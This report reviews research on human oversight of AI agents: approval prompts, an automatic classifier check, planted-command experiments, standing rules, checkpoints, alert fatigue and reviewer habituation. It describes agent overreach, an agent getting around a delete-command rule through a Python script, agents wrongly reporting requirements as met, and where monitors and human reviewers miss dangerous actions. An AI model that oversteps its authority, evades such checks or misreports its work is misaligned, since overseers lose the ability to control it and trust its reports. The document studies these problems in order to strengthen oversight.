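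These limits assume that the auditor catches every error in the sample. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, the limit for 300 items rises to about 1.25%. Errors are very rare among unflagged outputs, so an auditor who reads only those is likely to miss more than usual. Mixing the sample into the ordinary queue without marking it avoids this problem, as long as reviewers can't see the scores.

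The sample also has to be random. Outputs that scored just below the threshold contain more errors, so checking them is a good way to find some, but a team can't use them to estimate how many confident mistakes lie far below it. The team can review more outputs near the threshold if it also samples from every lower score band and weights the results by the size of each band. The random sample also provides training examples for the next classifier of errors that the current one scores as safe, like the posts that nobody reviewed in Lykouris and Weng's simulation. The team can infer little about a new AI model or filter from an earlier audit, so it needs a new sample whenever either changes.

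## How often people are interrupted to approve an agent's actions

An AI agent that needs permission usually stops work until someone answers, so each request interrupts a person, whereas a flagged transcript can wait until a reviewer has time. One session can involve hundreds of file operations and shell commands, and whoever sets up the agent has to decide which of them justify an interruption.

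### Approval prompts and their alternatives

Some approval prompts let a person edit an action as well as allow or refuse it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Alternatives to approval prompts change what the person decides and when.

| Method | What the person decides | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Whether one action may run | Just before it runs | Many prompts, nearly all routine |
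| Standing rule | Whether to allow, ask about or forbid a kind of action | Before the work starts | The rule may not fit a later case |
| Plan approval | Whether the intended steps make sense | Before the work starts | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Checkpoint | Whether the work so far is right | At chosen points | Harm can happen between checkpoints |
| Review at the end | Whether to keep the finished work | Afterwards | Some actions are irreversible |
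| Automatic check | Nothing, unless the software asks | Just before an action runs | The software misses some harmful actions |

Many tools combine these methods. The coding agent Devin, for example, asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check for the company's coding agent. Reading files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass checks them again. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. The user gets a prompt only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

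Anthropic tested this check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The first pass alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the unwanted ones. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because the test included only 52 unwanted actions, the true miss rate with both passes could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent.

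### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment that compared this kind of check with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The method resembles threat image projection at airports, with one planted threat per person.

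The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
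| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have blocked 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone. However, people would have seen a prompt for every action. People refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

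Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

### Problems with the comparison

The testers were not working on their own projects, so none of their own work was at risk. Some may have reasoned that no command could do much damage in a test environment. Developers protecting their own files might check commands more closely, although, unlike the testers, they don't think someone is watching them.

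Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side of the comparison, so we can't tell whether the testers failed to recognise danger or were very reluctant to refuse. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse, their sensitivity (d') would be about 0.8, and they would be poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused only one harmless prompt in 6,000, d' would be about 2.5, as good as that of the reviewer in the queue of 10,000 outputs. In that case, they would have missed dangerous commands because their criterion for refusing was extremely strict, or because they approved without reading.

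The decline over a session is also hard to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest. Habit, the rarity of dangerous commands and lapses of attention could also contribute.

The test may have favoured the classifier because it judges whether the user authorised an action. A command inserted by researchers probably had little to do with the tester's task, whereas a real agent's harmful actions often look like steps towards the user's goal. The classifier's miss rate was 11% in this test and 17% in an earlier test on real unwanted actions. The difference is consistent with this explanation, but the earlier test was small and may have used an older version of the classifier.

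Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers can leave it running for longer. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the automatic check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation that the check resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

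These objections make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work. They cast less doubt on the conclusion that the classifier did better, because developers would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the classifier.

### Approvals in ordinary work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a careful user might approve nearly as many.

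Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, 13 times the rate for single actions. They evidently don't approve everything, but the higher rate doesn't mean that they detect danger better in plans, because people can also reject a plan when the agent misunderstood them or chose a clumsy method.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Reading a plan helps a person spot a misunderstanding, but a prompt showing a single command is better suited to catching a dangerous one, so approving plans can't fully replace checking individual actions.

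Many users reduce the number of prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. If a team adds prompts without considering these habits, some users will turn them all off.

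Developers who review agents' code carefully may be less careful with agents' actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, but 61% of them often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of the seven kinds were reading passwords and other secrets, which 21% of all respondents often approved without close review, and using the internet or connected tools, which 36% did.

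Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. All of these figures are self-reported.

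Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a language model to grade harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their tasks could explain some of the gap.

### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

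Standing rules should spare people many routine decisions and leave them more attention for the rest. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. The task required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

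One group approved or refused every action. In another, a language model allowed some actions and asked the person about the rest. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
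| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment for the actions and their order, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules didn't reliably save time. People spent an average of 129 seconds writing rules and answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for people asked to approve every action.

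The rules did little to limit the assistant because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 times overreach went ahead in this group, people approved it at a prompt 133 times, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action that involved private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked them all without hindering the task. Only ten of the 35 people chose that rule.

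Yan's data don't show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected, or they took a prompt to mean that the action fitted their rules. They saw prompts only for actions they had marked "ask", so the approval rates at prompts are not a fair comparison. The overall blocking rates avoid this problem because they include every action. Yan also added 19 people to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, but without them the gap between standing rules and approving every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

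Blocking overreach is an imperfect measure of catching errors. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, even though the original request didn't mention insurance. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which seems harmless. But people approved all seven actions more often with standing rules, including reading private messages (74% with rules and 35% without).

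The group asked to approve each action also blocked about 6% of the required ones. Treating that as the false alarm rate gives a d' of about 1.8. This group did much better than Anthropic's testers, but 39% of the actions it saw were overreach and the prompts described them in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones.

Yan's experiment also shows that a person can approve actions that a good filter has caught. The automatic review referred all seven overreach actions to the person, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code's automatic check, by contrast, doesn't ask a person about most of the actions it blocks.

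Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A classifier that catches 89% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest would flag nine dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person would then review only 49 actions, of which 18% would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all the agent's actions. If that person blocked only 54% of the dangerous actions, like Yan's group with automatic review, about five of the ten would be stopped. Automatically blocking everything the classifier flagged would stop nine, though the agent would have to find another way to do the 40 harmless things. These rates come from different tests, but the example shows why a team should measure what people do with escalated actions before giving them the final say.

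Learning rules from past approvals carries a related risk. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. Software that turned 20 tired approvals into an "allow" rule would permanently allow actions the person may not have considered carefully. They also suggest letting people reject either a single action or the whole approach, so that the agent doesn't try again with a slightly different command.

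### Checkpoints during a long task

Permission prompts cover what an agent may do. A person may also want to check whether the agent is doing the job correctly, and a few well-timed checkpoints may be enough for that. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model for timing these checkpoints.

The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents. When something went wrong, most people followed the same sequence. They looked at the result (confirmation), went back through the steps to find the first error (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while it repeated the work from there (redo). More frequent checks add confirmation time but shorten the search for the error and reduce the work that has to be repeated.

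Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + T*(m − 1)]

Here T* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end, and the sum covers every step m at which the first error could occur. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance that the first error comes at step m is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). A program works backwards from the last step to find the best next checkpoint from each position.

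An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes the task without error only 35% of the time. With one check at the end, it has to repeat 4.1 steps on average, assuming it gets them right the second time. An extra check after step 5 lowers this to 2.6. If a step takes 20 seconds, the extra check saves about 30 seconds of repeated work, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than that. For an agent that gets 99% of steps right, the saving is only about five seconds.

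Under this model, fewer checkpoints are therefore optimal as agents improve, no matter how harmful the remaining errors are. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model accounts only for time, and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions.

In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with checking only at the end. Almost all of the saving came from early errors, for which the time fell by about 29%. It fell by about 2% for errors in the middle and rose by 4.5% for late errors. Of the participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

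The test measured time and preference but did not report what share of errors people caught. The model is built on the assumption that people always recognise a wrong result at a checkpoint, but participants in the earlier observations missed an error in five of 40 trials. The test also had errors in six of each person's seven trials, so people had good reason to look carefully. At realistic error rates, they might approve a checkpoint as casually as they approve a command. The experiment did not include approval of every step, so it supports adding a few checkpoints to an agent that has none, but not replacing frequent prompts with checkpoints.

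### Prompts and logs that people can't judge

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without review. In another 31, some of which may overlap with the 80, the user got a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. For instance, approving "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, so they don't show how common either problem is.

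Rules that match the text of a command have the same weakness. An agent that can't use the usual delete command can delete the file with a short Python program instead.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on a provisional copy of the files and showing the user the actual changes at the end. Their software asks for permission in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret, because that can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, it needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's approval. No people took part in the test, so it is unknown whether users would have noticed the damage.

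Showing people more of what an agent did doesn't guarantee that they find its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how to display a web-browsing agent's steps, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the existing display, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. They asked the agent how much annual aquarium passes would save a family, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

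The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between summaries, which may account for some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

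The third study added requirements and assumptions to the original display and linked them to the evidence. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, and that accuracy rose only because they accepted two more correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks beside the requirements may have reassured them, even when the agent had wrongly reported a requirement as met.

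With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Its results are still a reason not to judge a display by how quickly or confidently people use it.

### Repeated warnings and alerts

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Vance and colleagues observed it in brain scans of people viewing computer security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and continued to fall with further repetitions. Activity fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

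*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance and colleagues, used brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week to show that attention to warnings declined but partly recovered overnight. In the paper's three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps became less likely to heed warnings about risky permissions, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings varied in appearance.

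Varying the look of approval prompts might therefore help people notice them, but it wouldn't help people understand an obscure command. And if every routine prompt looks different, the dangerous ones still don't stand out.

Hospital computers also show doctors many alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts shown to 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

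The researchers compared two explanations for why clinicians accept fewer alerts. If clinicians are overloaded, they should accept fewer when they get many at once or see the same ones repeatedly. If they become desensitised, they should respond well to a new alert at first and then less and less. The results for reminders favoured overload. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so three more would correspond to a drop of about two-thirds. Reminders counted as repeats if the clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a further 10% drop in acceptance.

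Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The number of patients a clinician saw also made no difference to acceptance. However, an earlier study they cite found that doctors' acceptance of alerts prompting them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

These are comparisons between clinicians, who may have differed in other ways, and accepting a reminder isn't always the right decision. The results still suggest that removing repeats is a better first step than redesigning the alert. A coding agent could ask once for permission to run a project's tests instead of each time, as long as the permission covers only that command. A rule that allows every Python program would also remove the prompts that matter.

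### Interruptions in the middle of a review

An approval prompt also affects the work it interrupts. A developer may be checking a long code change when a permission request from another agent arrives, or a transcript reviewer may have to stop reading to answer an urgent escalation.

Even an interruption of a few seconds can make people lose their place in a task. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann and colleagues had people perform a series of steps in a fixed order and keep track of where they were. Interruptions that averaged 4.4 seconds tripled how often people did the wrong step next, and interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled it. People did not make more mistakes within the steps, which suggests that they had lost their place rather than their general concentration.

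Answering an approval prompt could easily take long enough that someone checking a report against a list of requirements might return to the wrong line and skip a requirement. The risk should be smaller when the screen shows which requirements they have already checked.

In *Distraction in Diagnostic Radiology* (2017), Williams and Drew had people look for signs of lung cancer in chest scans and interrupted half of the searches with arithmetic problems. The interruptions made searches longer but not less accurate. Eye tracking suggested that people forgot which parts of the lung they had already examined and searched them again.

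*Do Telephone Call Interruptions Have an Impact on Radiology Resident Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2014), by Balint and colleagues, compared phone records with errors made by trainee radiologists on call. One additional call in the hour before a report was associated with a 12% higher likelihood of an error. Busy shifts bring more calls and probably harder cases, so the calls may not have caused the errors.

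Together, these studies suggest that interrupted reviewers take longer if they have time to go back and skip something if they don't, so time pressure would make interruptions more harmful. None of the three studies involved people checking AI output, but a team could test this by interrupting reviewers at random while they check work with planted errors.

The timing of a prompt may also affect how people answer it. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. A developer in the middle of a review has a similar reason to get rid of a prompt, and approving it is usually the fastest way to do so.

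An agent could hold non-urgent questions until the reviewer finishes an item, and work on something else in the meantime. Software could mark the line or file where the reviewer stopped, which should reduce skipped steps and repeated searches. For actions that can't wait, the safer default is to refuse if nobody answers. Zhong and colleagues' software does this when a request for file access times out, so a busy person doesn't approve a request by ignoring it.

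## How scrutiny changes over months of reviewing

Over months, a person who reviews an AI agent's work learns how often the agent is right and may start to check it less. Checking less can be sensible if the agent makes few mistakes, but dangerous if the reviewer has just got used to approving. Approval records look the same in both cases, so it is easier to show that reviewers' behaviour changes than to explain why.

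### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking a system less when it has usually been right. Automation bias is a tendency to rely on a system's advice instead of looking for other evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, such as approving code because the agent reported in its summary that the code was tested, or to overlook a problem that the system didn't flag. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey review research on both and treat them as overlapping effects of how people use their attention. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention.

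Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in 1993 with a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The software sometimes missed a fault, which participants then had to notice and correct. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than the others did. Participants caught failures well when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

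A developer who reviews an agent's code between other jobs is in a similar position, and has little reason to look closer when the agent performs steadily. But the simulation ran in half-hour sessions, so it can't show how scrutiny changes over months.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents, mostly Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. Over about seven months of 2025, these reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews, each of which approved the change, requested changes or only commented. The table compares the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience.

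| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The typical reviewer submitted only 17 reviews, so a tenth of one person's experience is less than two reviews. The tenths may also contain different people. If the researchers sorted the pooled reviews by review number, the last tenth came mostly from the busiest reviewers. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews avoids this problem and shows a smaller but still clear change, with approvals rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

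The median time to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Both figures are measured from when the agent opened the pull request, so they include waiting time and can't show how long anyone spent reading.

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about 10 percentage points higher. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both rates would have risen. The comparison covers reviewers as a group because only 26 had enough reviews of agents' code in both periods to measure how each one changed.

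The researchers also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of calendar date. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted approval from the number of reviews the person had already done and the date. More experience went with more approval for 65% of reviewers, and a later date did for only 46%. The average coefficients were +0.11 and −0.007. This suggests approval rose with each person's experience rather than because all agents' code improved over the same period. But each person's experience increases with the date, so a regression on 17 reviews can barely separate the two effects.

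Scrutiny can also fall with experience because the code has improved. Developers who work with an agent for months may learn which jobs it does well and how to word instructions, which would improve the code they receive. The median size of pull requests stayed flat, but a change can become more correct without getting shorter.

### Justified trust, backlog or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may trust the code with good reason, because experience has shown them that it is usually sound. They may be approving code to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have habituated, as people do to repeated prompts, and stopped inspecting closely.

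The researchers favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that if trust were justified, reviewers would approve more but inspect as thoroughly as before. That argument is weak because a comment usually records a problem, so a reviewer who reads just as carefully but finds fewer problems will also approve more and comment less.

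Nobody can tell these cases apart without knowing how good the code was. Suppose reviewers approve 60% of sound changes throughout, and at first approve 5% of faulty ones. Either of two different developments would then produce the observed rise in approvals.

| | Share of changes that are sound | Share of faulty changes approved | Approval rate | Faulty changes approved per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
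| Early reviews | 42% | 5% | 28% | 3 |
| Later, if the code improved | 68% | 5% | 42% | 2 |
| Later, if reviewers relaxed | 42% | 30% | 42% | 17 |

To test whether reviewers have begun to miss more errors, experts could recheck a random sample of early and late changes without knowing when each was written or whether the reviewer approved it. Teams could also plant errors, as long as the early and late ones are equally difficult to catch. Neither method would show whether backlog or habituation was responsible. To find out, a team could shorten the queues of some randomly chosen reviewers for a few weeks. Their hit rate should recover if backlog was the cause, but would be more likely to stay low if the cause was habituation.

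*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing data on quality. It covers a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, during which AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did fixes after merging.

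The flat revert rate counts against a large rise in harmful approvals. It doesn't show that human reviewers caught as many errors as before, because automated reviewers, which by then covered more changes than people did, may have caught what people missed. The rate also leaves out errors that nobody later noticed. And because each developer was merging nearly twice as many changes, nearly twice as many changes per developer were reverted.

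Lighter review seems to extend beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human review comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests with no review at all fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. A larger share of agents' changes now gets some review, though each review may be less thorough.

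### What people say, and what they catch

In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 regular users of generative AI described checking its output less after it had repeatedly done well. One examined a system's work at first, then decided it was doing well and stopped thinking about it. Another would not use AI output directly for important work but readily accepted it when little was at stake. A third realised how little they had been checking only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

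The researchers then had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one solution was correct, one had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and one had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round. When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

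A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so it is only weak evidence that one correct solution can make people complacent again.

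People with better Python skills fixed more silent defects, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Months of supervising agents may therefore do little to help reviewers who don't also maintain their skill in the work they review.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that using agents erodes people's ability to catch the agents' mistakes. The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. Catching mistakes requires knowing the work well and keeping track of what the agent is doing. People maintain both abilities by doing the work themselves, which is what the agent replaces. As agents improve, people practise less and step in less often, so they are least prepared for the rare failure that requires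 them.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the agents. If developers use approvals as a training signal, a tired reviewer's approvals would reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would encourage reviewers to scrutinize the work even less. The paper presents this loop as a risk but doesn't measure it.

One reply is that reading everything an agent produces would defeat the purpose of using it. If an agent is wrong once in a thousand times and its mistakes are easy to fix, a reviewer who checks every output wastes time. The ideal reviewer in Lijo's model also stops checking once errors are rare enough. On this view, falling scrutiny is a sign that reviewers have learned from experience.

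The reply is sound if reviewers know the current error rate, but they learn less about it as they check less. If 1% of changes are faulty, a reviewer who reads all of them and catches 80% of errors will find eight in 1,000 changes, and 16 if the rate doubles. A reviewer who reads one change in ten will find about one and then about two, a difference too small to notice. Checking less is therefore easier to defend when somebody else keeps measuring the error rate, and when the reviewer's estimate includes rare but very serious mistakes.

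Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a document for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow and authorise. This difference makes oversight harder, but it doesn't show that people lose skill by overseeing agents.

### Measured loss of skill

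The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for highlighting growths. It compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval about 1.5 to 10.5).

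The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall in the detection rate remained after adjustment for age and sex. Other changes between the two periods could explain it, since the study had no group of doctors who never used the software. The detection rate also isn't a hit rate, because nobody knew how many patients had adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per patient was unchanged.

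Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have searched less actively after getting used to the software pointing things out. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity would be intact for whatever they looked at, but they would look at less. Reduced searching would be easier to reverse than forgetting.

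A later Norwegian trial found no decline in the share of patients in whom doctors detected a growth of at least 5 mm. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
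|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the software was removed differed reliably from its rate before the software was introduced. The less experienced doctors appeared to keep part of their gain, but this disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. Three of those with lower rates did few colonoscopies after the removal, which raised the group's overall figure. The results for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. These doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it, perhaps because they paid it little attention. If so, they had little reason to lose skill by using it.

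Experts losing skills is a different problem from novices failing to learn them. In randomised experiments cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that developers who learned a new programming library with AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, all of which a code reviewer needs to do. In colonoscopy, by contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with detection software later performed better, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. The results may differ because colonoscopy software points to something the trainee can then examine, whereas a coding agent can do the whole exercise.

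None of these studies measured whether people get worse at finding errors in AI output after months of reviewing it. Skill loss in reviewers is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin and conflicting.

### Remedies that work over weeks

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one person reviews too many of an agent's pull requests, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks. Neither group tested its suggestion. Rotation should help if reviewers approve more because they have habituated, but if they have learned where an agent can be trusted, it replaces them with people who know less about both the agent and the code. A team could test whether rotation helps by rotating a random half of its reviewers each month and comparing the share of planted errors that rotated and unrotated reviewers catch.

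Yu and colleagues also propose a second inspection when someone approves many changes in a row. This too is untested, and its usefulness depends on how often people normally approve. At the 42% approval rate in the last tenth of reviews, ten approvals in a row would happen by chance in about one of every 5,000 sets of ten, so such a run is worth inspecting. At the 97% rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, 22% of all sets of 50 would contain only approvals, so flagging every such run would mostly pick out ordinary work. The second reviewer's time would be better spent there on a random sample of approvals.

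Feedback on missed errors has more support. After the first round of *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and they fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely than before to do extra checks, but they more often recognised a defect when they saw evidence of it. Every participant got the feedback, so practice may account for some of the gain. Some also said the feedback had made them suspect a trap, and that suspicion might not last long at work. Planted errors can supply such feedback regularly, and if one success is enough to restore complacency, a monthly report of misses will be too infrequent.

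Regular unaided work is the remedy with the longest experimental record. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the finding that periodically returning control to the operator counters complacency as well established. That research concerns attention to an automated task, and doesn't show that occasional practice preserves expertise over months or years.

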